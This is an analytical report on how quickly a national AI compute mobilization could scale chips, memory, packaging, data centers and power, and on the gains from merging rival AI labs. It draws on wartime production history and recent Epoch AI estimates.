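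War production makes it easier to separate the effect of experience from the time trend because output rose, levelled off and fell according to military needs. Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by spring 1944, while labour hours per vehicle kept falling. Lafond and colleagues studied 152 monthly records of labour productivity, early and late costs for 523 products, and ten series of contract prices. They attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to the time trend.

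The average hides the fact that some products became much cheaper with experience while others barely changed. The time trend may also include effects of mobilization, such as new machines that the government bought for many industries at once. The even split is therefore a poor guide to how costs would have changed without the war.

Liberty ships were long a standard example of learning by doing. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1997) used newly available records from Calship, one of the largest yards, and found that as output per worker rose, capital equipment per worker also rose and quality fell. The faster the yard worked, the more likely its ships were to develop dangerous cracks. The published version (Thompson 2001) concludes that estimates of learning are sensitive to the new data on capital and that part of the measured gain came at the expense of quality.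 Learning still mattered, but practice alone could not have produced the same gains.

In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) studies what made aircraft plants improve. The military sent more orders to plants it expected to deliver quickly, so simply comparing plants would be misleading. Instead, he measured demand for each production line by the national output of the same broad type of aircraft at all other plants. Decisions to buy more bombers and fewer fighters depended mainly on strategy rather than on the efficiency of any one plant.

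His data cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models. An extra 1 percent of demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent, after adjusting for how intensively plants used their equipment. The gain over the following year was 60 to 100 percent larger in plants already running close to capacity. These plants were more likely to adopt assembly lines, subcontract work and limit absenteeism. Plants with spare capacity could use it to meet new orders, so they had less reason to change.

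This evidence is the strongest support for placing very large orders with an industry that seems to have no spare capacity. But aircraft makers started with methods close to handwork, so they had unusually large room to improve. An industry that already automates its factories and runs them day and night might respond much less to the same pressure.

### Field's case that mobilization lowered productivity

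Field finds that manufacturing became less productive during the war. He agrees that the cost of individual weapons fell, but disagrees about what happened when factories changed products. In one of his examples, a country stops making B-24s, refits its factories and starts making B-29s at a much higher cost. Costs fall during each production run, but bomber production as a whole may not become more efficient.

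Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cost of a B-24 falls from 100 to 40, and the cost of a B-29 then falls from 300 to 120. If a B-29 is worth three B-24s, the cost of each B-24's worth of bomber is still 40 after the switch. If it is worth only two, that cost has risen to 60. Nobody can use market prices to determine how many B-24s a B-29 was worth, because the government was the only buyer.

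Field notes another weakness in the optimistic wartime statistics. By 1944, more than half of the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production came from hours worked, which officials scaled up by assuming that productivity was growing, so the index cannot be used to test whether productivity actually grew.

Field prefers to compare 1941 with 1948, which avoids the war years. Manufacturing productivity, measured against both labour and capital, fell by 1.4 percent a year over that period, after rising by about 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. In his account, shortages led companies to hoard materials, and production stopped and started as parts ran out.

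Ilzetzki and Field can both be right, because Ilzetzki follows the same aircraft model on the same line while Field measures a whole sector as its products change. Ilzetzki's result matters more to a government that wants one product quickly, while Field's matters more for the cost to the rest of the economy and for whether the gains last. Peacetime evidence supports Field's doubts about lasting gains. Benkard (1999), in *Learning and Forgetting*, finds that experience in building commercial aircraft fades over time and that only some of it carries over to a company's next model.

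### Three modern ramps

In early 2022 the United States made about 14,000 standard 155-millimetre artillery shells a month. Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised demand far beyond that. In January 2023 the Army aimed for 90,000 a month within two years, and it later set a target of 100,000 by October 2025. Output was about 28,000 in October 2023 and about 40,000 in mid-2025, by which time the Army had moved its target to 2026. Production therefore grew about 1.4-fold a year from early 2022 to mid-2025.

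The United States did not convert civilian factories to make shells and had little spare capacity. A government-owned plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania, had made shell bodies since the 1950s. The country had not produced TNT since 1986, and the plant it ordered in 2024 was not due to open until 2028. Money for shells could not help much until companies had rebuilt the production lines and supply chains that had disappeared during decades of small orders.

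Covid vaccines are the strongest modern counterexample. BioNTech started work on its vaccine in January 2020, Pfizer joined in March, and American regulators authorized it for emergency use that December. The two companies made more than 70 million doses in 2020 and about 3 billion in 2021, roughly 40 times as many. BioNTech bought a working drug plant in Marburg, Germany, in autumn 2020 and began making vaccine material there within about five months.

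But 3 billion doses need only about 90 kilograms of mRNA, the genetic material that makes the vaccine work, because each dose contains 30 millionths of a gram. The hard parts were achieving purity, obtaining special fats and filling vials, and the drug industry already knew how to do much of that.

New chip factories have been slower to build than nearly all the wartime plants. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in April 2021 and started volume production in late 2024, about three and a half years later. It blamed a shortage of skilled workers for part of the delay. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, which uses older technology, took about 32 months. Companies also delay factories when they lack customers or money. Intel announced a site in Ohio in 2022 and planned to start production there in 2025, but later moved the date to 2030 or after.

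### Regularities that could carry over

| Case | Start | Volume production | Delay | Growth in fastest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft | May 1940 | August 1942, at a rate of 50,000 a year | 27 months | 3.2-fold |
| US merchant ships | January 1941 | September 1942, a million tons in a month | 20 months | About 7-fold |
| Synthetic rubber | December 1941 | Late 1943 | About 2 years | About 10-fold |
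| Enriched uranium | February 1943 | July 1945, enough for one bomb | 29 months | Not comparable |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | January 2020 | Mid-2021 | About 18 months | About 40-fold |
| US artillery shells | February 2022 | Below target in mid-2025 | Over 3 years | 1.4-fold on average |
| TSMC's first Arizona factory | April 2021 | Late 2024 | About 3.5 years | Not comparable |

The wartime programmes took 20 to 29 months to reach volume production, even though they had public money, priority for materials and, at the start, an economy with idle workers. A government facing a one-year emergency would gain very little from new factories and would have to rely on existing capacity. Programmes reached volume production sooner where companies had already finished the design. The aircraft programme began before Pearl Harbor, so counting from the attack makes it look faster than it was.

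Wartime output grew fastest from a small base. Within two years of its fastest year, every product's output was less than doubling annually. Limits on supply explain only part of the slowdown, because the military had all the ships and aircraft it needed by 1944. Still, the years of sevenfold and tenfold growth are poor guides to how fast an already large industry could grow. Sales of AI computing power were already growing about 2.5-fold a year without a mobilization, roughly the rate aircraft deliveries reached in 1942.

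Converting existing factories saved the most time when the new product resembled the old one. Drug plants could make a new vaccine within months, and car plants could make fighters within about a year, once they had new tools. Where no similar industry existed, as with enriched uranium, the government could borrow companies' engineers and managers, but it had to wait for every plant to be built.

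## How fast AI compute could be built under mobilization

A government that wanted more AI compute would have to order it from companies with full order books. How much it gained would depend on which steps between the order and a working cluster it could speed up.

Berg and Ho assume that 80 percent of a national project's compute spending would buy hardware. Only part of that money would reach the factories that make AI chip components. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, which design most AI chips, spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 memory accounted for 63 percent of this spending, packaging for 15 percent and the logic chip that does the arithmetic for about 13 percent. A project with NASA's peak share of GDP, about $244 billion a year, could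 pay the four companies' 2025 component bill more than four times over, but the factories could not deliver four times as much.

### Logic chips and the machines that print them

Chip makers print logic chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. Dean estimates that one wafer yields about 28 working chips the size of an H100. According to Epoch AI, the world produced 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers in the period that supplied 2025's AI chips, and TSMC made about 90 percent of them. The four designers used about 12 percent. Most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment.

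A production line for phone processors can make AI chips of the same generation once engineers change the masks, the stencils that carry the chip pattern. Logic chips enter production about 16 weeks before the finished AI chip ships, so shifting another 12 percent of advanced wafers from other customers to AI could double its supply of logic chips in about four months. But the Defense Production Act does not bind factories in Taiwan. The US government would have to persuade TSMC, or press American customers such as Apple to give up wafers.

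This reserve is shrinking as AI takes a larger share of wafers. Dean calculated that AI chips would need at most about 40 percent of TSMC's advanced capacity by 2027. After that, he expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in AI chip production, measured by silicon area, from 1.65-fold to 1.25-fold a year.

New factories take longer. TSMC kept its 2026 investment budget at $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), and had nearly 25 construction projects under way. Construction time depends heavily on location. TSMC's second Arizona factory should start production in the third quarter of 2027, more than four and a half years after the company announced it, according to Wallstreetcn's report on TSMC's results call (2026). The same report says a factory in Tainan, Taiwan, announced in October 2026, should start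 in the first half of 2028. That is less than two years, about as fast as the wartime plants, although TSMC may have prepared the site earlier. TSMC also expects its capacity for 2-nanometre chips, its newest generation, to more than double in 2027, according to United Daily News (2026).

The most advanced chip factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns. Only ASML makes them. It sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

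ASML planned to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 percent in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Together the two increases would raise capacity by 69 percent. The company still expects demand to exceed supply in both years, and some customers want to order for 2029 and 2030, according to *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (IBTimes Australia, 2026).

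Washington cannot place priority orders with ASML, a Dutch company, though it could ask the Dutch government to help decide who receives its EUV machines. Shifting more of the existing machines' capacity to AI chips would have a larger effect. *Europe 2031* estimates that the world's EUV machines could in theory produce chips for 780 to 870 GW of AI compute between 2026 and 2031, and assumes that AI gets about half of their capacity. Giving AI a larger share would mean fewer new phones and computers, but it would not have to wait for ASML to build more machines.

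### Packaging and memory

Advanced packaging joins the logic chip to its memory on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC's version, called CoWoS, was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025. Its capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Growth slowed from about 2.6-fold in 2024 to 1.9-fold in 2025, much as growth in aircraft production slowed after its first burst.

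State priority would free little packaging capacity, because the four designers already use 80 to 85 percent of it. A government could help more by supporting another supplier. Intel has a competing packaging method, and the US government already owns about 10 percent of Intel.

Memory became the tightest constraint in 2025. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic chip quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, and all three had effectively sold out when Epoch AI reviewed the market in May 2026. Epoch expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines. Government money would therefore add little unless it covered years that private customers would not.

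Redirecting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Chinese customers would no longer add much supply. They bought many HBM stacks in 2024, including an estimated 7 million from Samsung in December alone, but new US export controls then shut most of them out, and American designers took nearly all of the supply.

Memory makers could convert ordinary memory lines to HBM, but Micron has said that HBM needs about three times as many wafers for the same amount of storage. They would also need to add equipment to stack the chips and connect the layers. The resulting shortage of ordinary memory would raise the price of phones, computers and ordinary servers.

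A project mainly for training models could also use chips with less memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM and its older B200 has 192, so the memory for two B300s would be enough for three B200s. The B200 is slower, especially at running finished models, which depends more on memory than training does.

### Servers and buildings

Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble the chips into servers. This work resembles other electronics assembly, and a company can add a production line within months if it has the parts. Priority orders would help most in getting scarce power supplies, cooling parts and network switches.

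The speed of data-center construction varies widely. In 2024 xAI, now SpaceXAI, installed its first 100,000-chip cluster, Colossus 1, in just over four months. Berg and Ho write that 16 months would normally be very impressive for a similar project. The company saved time by converting a disused appliance factory in Memphis, much as wartime mobilizations converted existing factories.

Larger sites take longer. Epoch AI found that companies need between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. The shortest time, 12 months, was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, where work started in February 2025. About 20 months later, in November 2026, the site had 946 MW of IT power (electricity for the computers, excluding cooling), so the real time was probably longer than projected. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out a finished building typically takes about 150 days.

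In November 2026 the largest AI data center was the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, with 1,037 MW of IT power. The largest planned site is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW due in the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

A government could speed up permits and move its sites to the front of the queue for transformers and switchgear. It would have more trouble finding workers. Over five years, OpenAI's construction plans alone would require about 20 percent of the existing workforce in skilled trades such as specialist electricians and mechanics, according to an analysis that the company commissioned and Lehane (2025) cites in a letter to the White House. Electricians usually train for four or five years, much longer than wartime welders did.

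### Epoch AI's calculation for a national project

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run a national project could complete by the end of 2027. They made one estimate based on money and another based on chips, then checked whether the country could supply enough power.

Their first method assumes that the project spends $244 billion a year for three years and puts 80 percent of it into hardware. One dollar buys 2.2×10¹⁰ FLOP per second of 16-bit computing power, which implies a price of about $45,000 for an H100. Each year's dollar buys 1.3 times as much as the previous year's, so three years of spending buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times as much as the first year's alone:

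0.8 × 3.99 × 244×10⁹ × 2.2×10¹⁰ = 1.7×10²² FLOP per second.

This equals about 17 million H100s. The project runs them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 percent of their peak speed. It also trains with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast:

1.7×10²² × 8.64×10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP.

The second method starts with the chips the United States would have anyway. Berg and Ho value the AI hardware already in the country at about $99 billion, using Nvidia's revenue and allowing for depreciation. They extend the trend in Nvidia's sales, which gives an average of about $230 billion of new American hardware a year. The total comes to 27 million H100-equivalents, which they say could perform about 3×10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

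Under the first method's assumptions, 27 million chips would provide only 1.9×10²⁹ FLOP. Reaching 3×10²⁹ would require about 64 percent of peak speed or a run of about 160 days. The difference hardly affects the conclusion, a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That would be about 400 times the compute of Grok 4 and 10,000 times that of GPT-4.

If training compute grew four- to fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025 without a national project, private companies would reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP between spring and late 2029. A national project that finished a training run of that size in December 2027 would be 1.3 to 1.9 years ahead, a little less than the two years Berg and Ho give.

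A 100-day run that ends in December 2027 has to start in September, so chips that arrive in the last months of the year would be too late. Leaving them out reduces the first method's hardware estimate by about an eighth. The second method also assumes that one training run uses every AI chip in the country, including those that serve customers and run experiments.

### Testing the power estimate

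Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, or about 274 watts each. They start from the 10,200 watts that a server with eight H100s can draw and add 10 percent for cooling and other overheads. They assume that new chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, and multiply the result by a utilization of 0.4.

Multiplying by 0.4 is probably a mistake. A chip running at 40 percent of its peak arithmetic speed uses more than 40 percent of its peak power, because it keeps drawing electricity while it waits for data, and moving the data takes energy too. In tests, H100 servers under heavy training loads have drawn roughly 80 percent of their rated power. The site also has to be able to supply the highest load, not just the average. Without the 0.4, the estimate rises to 18.5 GW.

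The efficiency assumption holds up better. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. Computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, as Berg and Ho assumed.

| Power per H100-equivalent | Basis | Power for 27 million |
|---|---|---|
| 274 W | Berg and Ho, with the 0.4 | 7.4 GW |
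| 550 W | Dean, chips made in 2027 | 14.9 GW |
| 700 W | Dean, chips made in 2026 | 18.9 GW |
| 750 W | Dean, chips made in 2025 | 20.3 GW |
| About 1,030 W | Colossus 2 in 2026, plus 20 percent for cooling | 28 GW |

If the project bought chips from the three years in the proportions that Dean projected, it would need about 16.5 GW. Even that may be too low, because Colossus 2 uses more power per H100-equivalent than any of Dean's figures. Epoch AI's later estimate of about 30 GW for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 is about 1,500 watts each, although that total includes many older, less efficient chips.

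The correction matters most for a run at a single site. Berg and Ho note that power companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, enough for their 7.4 GW but only about half of 16.5 GW. They also suggest enlarging sites already under construction in Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, and drawing on nearby power plants. This would take about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 percent of Pennsylvania's at 7.4 GW, and 8 percent or 25 percent at 16.5 GW.

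They suggest that the government could requisition the power under the Defense Production Act, but the act's requisition title lapsed in 1953. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act is a closer fit. It lets the energy secretary order power plants to run, and grid operators to deliver electricity, during an emergency.

No planned site is close to the required size. The five largest in Epoch AI's ranking would have a combined 9.1 GW of IT power by 2028, or about 11 GW with cooling. Dean expected companies to spread their largest runs over two or three data centers. Even if a 16.5 GW run were split among three sites, each would need to be about twice as large as the Wisconsin campus.

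### Spending and chips since July 2025

Private companies spent far more than Berg and Ho assumed. The four largest cloud companies planned about $760 billion of capital spending in 2026, compared with the $230 billion of American AI hardware that Berg and Ho expected in an average year. The $760 billion also includes buildings and foreign data centers, but these do not explain a threefold difference.

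Chip deliveries were also ahead of Berg and Ho's estimate. Epoch AI reports that the world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents. The main designers shipped about 4.5 million in the fourth quarter alone, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. If shipments had stayed at that rate, the world would have had about 38 million by the end of 2026. With 70 percent of them, the share that *AI 2027* and *Europe 2031* roughly assume, the United States would have reached 27 million a year earlier than Berg and Ho projected.

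Their price assumption has proved more accurate. At $40 billion a gigawatt and Colossus 2's compute per gigawatt, an H100-equivalent costs roughly $34,000 to $41,000, including its share of the building. Their figures imply about $44,000 for 2026, while Dean projected $20,000.

The United States therefore probably has enough chips for a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP. The run would take about 29 million H100-equivalents for 100 days, which should be well under the national total by late 2027. But the chips are spread over many sites and companies, which makes the run difficult. The 13 large American data centers that Epoch AI tracked in late 2025 held only about 15 percent of the world's AI compute.

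Epoch AI's timelines for individual sites give a more cautious estimate. The largest single site in late 2027, in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should have about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for 2.4×10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. The six largest sites together should have about 10 million. If a project could run them as one system, they would perform about 7×10²⁸ FLOP in that time, roughly a third of Berg and Ho's figure. The sites belong to different companies and use different kinds of chips, so running them together would also be a hard software problem.

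A project that began in January 2027 would have one year of purchases instead of three. By the first method's figures, $244 billion would buy about 7 million H100-equivalents that year, and many of those would replace private orders or arrive too late. The project would have to get most of its compute from chips that companies already owned.

### Power construction in the United States and China

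China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51 GW, according to OpenAI's Lehane, who asked the White House to set a target of 100 GW a year. OpenAI would benefit from such a target. More than four-fifths of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce only a fraction of their rated output, but most of the American additions were solar panels and batteries, so the gap remains large.

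The 16.5 GW that a national project might need is about 4 percent of the generating capacity China added in 2024 and about a third of what the United States added. Chinese planners could fit it into an ordinary year's construction, but in the United States it would compete with factories, homes and private data centers.

Equipment lead times and permitting also slow American projects. Lehane reports that lead times for critical grid equipment often exceed two years, and that one Midwestern transmission line took 13 years to complete. Power plants larger than 3 GW have historically taken about five years. Large gas turbine makers have long order books, so a priority order would mainly move one customer ahead of another. Money is a smaller problem. Berg and Ho estimate that 7.4 GW of gas plants would cost about $8 billion. At that rate, 16.5 GW would cost about $18 billion, a small part of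 one year's budget.

Lehane argues that federal grants and loans could cut the wait for transformers and cables from years to months. That is optimistic, because manufacturers would first have to expand their factories and train workers.

Using spare capacity on the existing grid would be faster. Power companies build enough plants for the hottest and coldest days, so many are partly idle the rest of the year. In 2025 Tyler Norris and his colleagues at Duke University estimated that the American grid could serve about 76 GW of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25 percent of their maximum yearly use when supplies were tight. A government could require data centers to do this in return for connecting them early. Local lines would still limit how much of this power could reach any one site.

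Generating power on site is another way to build faster. Latitude Media reports that the large cloud companies named capacity as their limiting factor in every quarterly earnings call in 2025, and that xAI was the fastest to bring new power online. xAI did this partly by running gas turbines next to its data centers, and the turbines drew complaints about air pollution. A state project could exempt itself from some rules, but opponents could still delay it in court.

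China, by contrast, can build power plants quickly but lacks advanced chips. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. China has 11.5 percent of the world's AI power capacity but 5 percent of its AI computing capacity, which implies that its hardware uses about two and a half times as much electricity for the same work as hardware elsewhere. Cheap power can make up for that inefficiency, but it cannot replace extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which export controls keep from Chinese companies.

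### What a government could convert and what it would have to build

As in wartime, a government would save the most time where existing factories could switch from a similar product.

| Step | Quickest gain from state priority | Time for new capacity | Closest wartime case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic chips | Move phone and computer production to AI chips in about four months | Under 2 years in Taiwan and over 4.5 in Arizona, counted from the announcement | Car plants making fighters |
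| EUV machines | Redirect deliveries | Output up 30 percent a year | Scarce machine tools |
| Packaging | Very little | About a year to double in 2025 | Expansion of aircraft plants |
| High-bandwidth memory | Convert some ordinary memory lines; buy chips with less memory | Shortage expected through 2027 | Partial conversion |
| Servers | Put scarce parts first in line | Months | Car plants making fighters |
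| Buildings | Use empty factories; speed up permits and equipment | 1 to 3.6 years to one gigawatt | Mixed |
| Power | Use spare grid capacity; take electricity from other users | 2 years or more for grid equipment, about 5 for a large plant | New plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford |

Conversion mostly moves capacity from one use to another, and it helps only when the next production step can keep up. Doubling the supply of logic chips would not add AI compute if there were no memory for the extra chips. If a state decided to mobilize in early 2027, the memory shortage would therefore limit the first year's gain almost regardless of the budget.

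Standard designs helped wartime factories, but they would probably slow the growth of AI computing power. Dean estimates that packaging and memory capacity can double each year, but that more difficult designs limit growth in chip production to 1.65-fold. The new designs also provide 1.35 times as much computing power per unit of silicon, so total computing power grows about 2.2-fold. If a government froze the design to keep production lines running smoothly, chip production would double each year, but the chips would not improve, so growth in computing power would fall to twofold.

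Permanent expansion could matter more after 2028, when Dean expects wafers to become the limit. If orders placed in 2027 let silicon production grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 1.25-fold, output would be 44 percent higher after two years. With chips still improving 1.35-fold a year, the industry would be about eight months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. TSMC and ASML were already planning for strong demand through 2028, so a government would have to persuade them to build beyond those plans, perhaps by promising to buy the output if private demand fell.

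### Losing Taiwan's factories

A war over Taiwan could lead a government to mobilize and, as Berg and Ho acknowledge, stop Nvidia from supplying the chips.

The loss would affect more than logic chips. TSMC does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan, and chips from its Arizona factory have had to be sent there for packaging. Many server manufacturers are Taiwanese too. Chips still in production would be stranded, leaving buyers with only finished stock.

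Companies other than TSMC produced about 10 percent of advanced wafers in 2025, almost as many as went into all AI chips that year, though AI demand for wafers has grown since. In principle, Samsung and Intel could switch their most advanced lines to AI chips. But designers would have to adapt each chip to a different manufacturing process, which usually takes more than a year. Packaging would probably be the harder gap to fill. Intel and other American suppliers could expand, but from a small base.

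ASML could also send machines meant for Taiwan elsewhere. Taiwan accounted for 32 percent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026 and the United States for 13 percent. New machines would be of little use until factories were ready for them, and the second Arizona factory is not due to start production until late 2027.

Suppose a war cut chip deliveries to a tenth of their normal rate at the end of 2026, when the United States had about 27 million H100-equivalents. The country would have about 28 million by the end of 2027. Without a war, it would have had about 39 million at the late-2025 delivery rate, and more if deliveries had sped up. Dean assumes that chips last about four years, so the stock would start to shrink around 2028 unless other suppliers had recovered by then.

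Control of the existing chips would become much more valuable. If a company's compute grew by only 10 percent a year, doubling it immediately would be equal to about seven years of growth, compared with six months if its compute grew fourfold a year.

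## Merging rival AI companies into one project

When chips are scarce, the quickest way to enlarge one AI project is to give it chips that other projects are already using. A merger puts several companies' compute under single control, so one training run or research programme can use all of it, although the world's total compute stays the same.

The consolidation multiplier is the merged project's compute divided by the compute of the largest company before the merger. If five companies of equal size merge, the multiplier is 5. If one company has 80 percent of the compute and four others share the rest, it is 1.25. A merger therefore gains most when the rivals are close in size, and the multiplier cannot exceed the number of companies that merge.

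A government can do this only once, because afterwards no large rivals remain to absorb. Any further growth has to come from new chips.

### Who uses the world's AI compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest American developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by then, but chips take weeks or months to install, and Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were running. The table therefore gives each company's share of both totals.

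| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 percent range | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
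| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% | 51% |

The range for DeepMind is especially wide because Google does not publish DeepMind's share of its compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that DeepMind receives about 46 percent of Google's running chips, with the rest serving cloud customers and products such as advertising. Meta uses roughly half of its AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

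Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A government could reach most of the world's AI chips by dealing with these five companies, but many of the chips are running work for the companies' customers.

### Three estimates of the multiplier

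In AI 2027, the American merger of November 2027 raises the leading company's share of world compute 2.5-fold, from 20 to 50 percent. At the scenario's growth rate of 3.4-fold a year, the formula for time saved gives nine months. The United States has about 70 percent of world compute in the story, but the merged project cannot easily use the other 20 percentage points.

The 50 percent figure is cautious compared with Dean's companion forecast. Dean expected OpenAI to use 20 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, Google's frontier developers 16 percent, xAI 12 percent and Meta's frontier developers 6 percent. These shares total 54 percent, not counting Anthropic.

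Berg and Ho's multiplier of 4 to 5 would save 12 to 14 months if growth is fourfold a year. They assume the merged project would devote the same fraction of its compute to its largest training run as companies do now. They do not list the companies or show the calculation.

Epoch AI's newer estimates allow a direct calculation. The five developers together had 6.13 million H100-equivalents and OpenAI had 1.74 million, so the multiplier is 3.5 and the merger would save about 11 months. These estimates are considerably uncertain. If DeepMind had 2.55 million and the other estimates are right, DeepMind was the leader and the multiplier is only 2.8. If each of OpenAI's rivals had nearly as much compute as its estimated range allows without overtaking OpenAI, the multiplier is 4.3.

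Merging OpenAI and DeepMind alone would provide about half of the benefit. Together they had 1.9 times OpenAI's compute, which would save five or six months. Adding Anthropic would increase the saving to about eight months, then adding Meta would increase it to ten and SpaceXAI to eleven. A government that met strong resistance could leave out the smaller companies and lose little of the benefit.

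A larger multiplier would require chips that no frontier developer was using. If the project also took all the other AI chips that Google and Meta were running, it would have up to 8.7 million H100-equivalents, or five times OpenAI's total. The true figure is somewhat lower because Google rents some of its chips to Anthropic. Google would have to turn away cloud customers, and both companies would lose much of the computing power behind their advertising businesses.

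| Merger | Leader before | Merged project | Multiplier | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, November 2027 | 20% of world compute | 50% of world compute | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Berg and Ho | Not given | Not given | 4–5 | 12–14 months |
| Five developers, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 6.13 million | 3.5 | 11 months |
| Five developers and all of Google's and Meta's AI chips, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | Up to 8.7 million | Up to 5 | Up to 14 months |
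| Five developers, projection for end of 2026 | 7.0 million | 20.6 million | 3 | 9 months |

The last row assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their compute in 2026 and that DeepMind and Meta tripled theirs, in line with the growth Epoch AI expected for the leaders and for the world. It gives SpaceXAI the 1.1 million H100-equivalents Epoch AI estimates it had left in mid-2026 after renting out part of its fleet. The projection is rough, but it shows that a later merger would help OpenAI proportionately less, because OpenAI is growing faster than most of the rivals it would absorb.

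The same trend explains most of the gap between the estimates. Half of the world's running compute at the end of 2025 was 6 to 8 million H100-equivalents, or 3.4 to 4.6 times what OpenAI was using. The merger in AI 2027 multiplies the leader's compute by only 2.5 because it comes two years later, when the leader already has a fifth of the world's compute.

A merged project would also grow more slowly than the leading company it replaced. Dean projects that the leader's AI compute will grow 3.4-fold a year, because the world's stock grows 2.25-fold and the leader's share of it rises about 1.5-fold. A merger would raise that share all at once, and the project would then grow only as fast as the world's stock. By these figures, a leading company that kept growing 3.4-fold a year without merging would overtake the merged project after a little over two years. At the recent growth rates reported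 by Epoch AI, fourfold a year for OpenAI and threefold for the world, overtaking it would take more than four years.

The figure for time saved therefore fits the start of a merged project better than its later years. The difference matters little if AI automates AI research within months, as in AI 2027, but much more over a decade.

### Customers, chips and sites

OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve around a billion users. If a merged project kept serving every company's customers, it would have much less than its full 6.13 million H100-equivalents for research, but OpenAI also had only part of its compute for research before the merger. If every company used the same share of its compute for customers, the merged project would still have 3.5 times as much research compute as OpenAI had alone. The multiplier would be lower only if the rivals used a larger share for customers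 than OpenAI did.

A government could instead have the project stop serving customers. All 6.13 million H100-equivalents would then be available for research and training, about seven times the 0.87 million that OpenAI was using for them, and the project would be about 17 months ahead. But customers pay for much of the industry's compute, and the government would have to replace that income. Anthropic's sales alone were running at $30 billion a year by the end of March 2026. The government would also be cutting supply during a shortage. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

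Companies seem to be shifting compute toward customers. Dean expected a leading developer to use 30 percent of its compute to serve customers in 2025 and 13 percent by the end of 2027. OpenAI used about half of its compute for customers in 2025, a larger share than in 2024.

Combining chips from different makers is a harder problem to solve. OpenAI and SpaceXAI use mostly Nvidia chips. About half of Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025 went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and the rest to Nvidia's and Google's. Google's own designs make up about three-quarters of its fleet, and AMD chips make up about a fifth of Meta's. Chips from different makers need different software, run at different speeds and are difficult to link efficiently in one training run.

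If a single run could use only Nvidia chips, the project could draw on roughly 3.5 to 4.2 million H100-equivalents, assuming DeepMind's mix resembles Google's whole fleet. That is 2.0 to 2.4 times OpenAI's total and would save six to eight months instead of eleven. The project could still run experiments or serve customers on the other chips, so it would lose less from mixed hardware than the single-run figure suggests.

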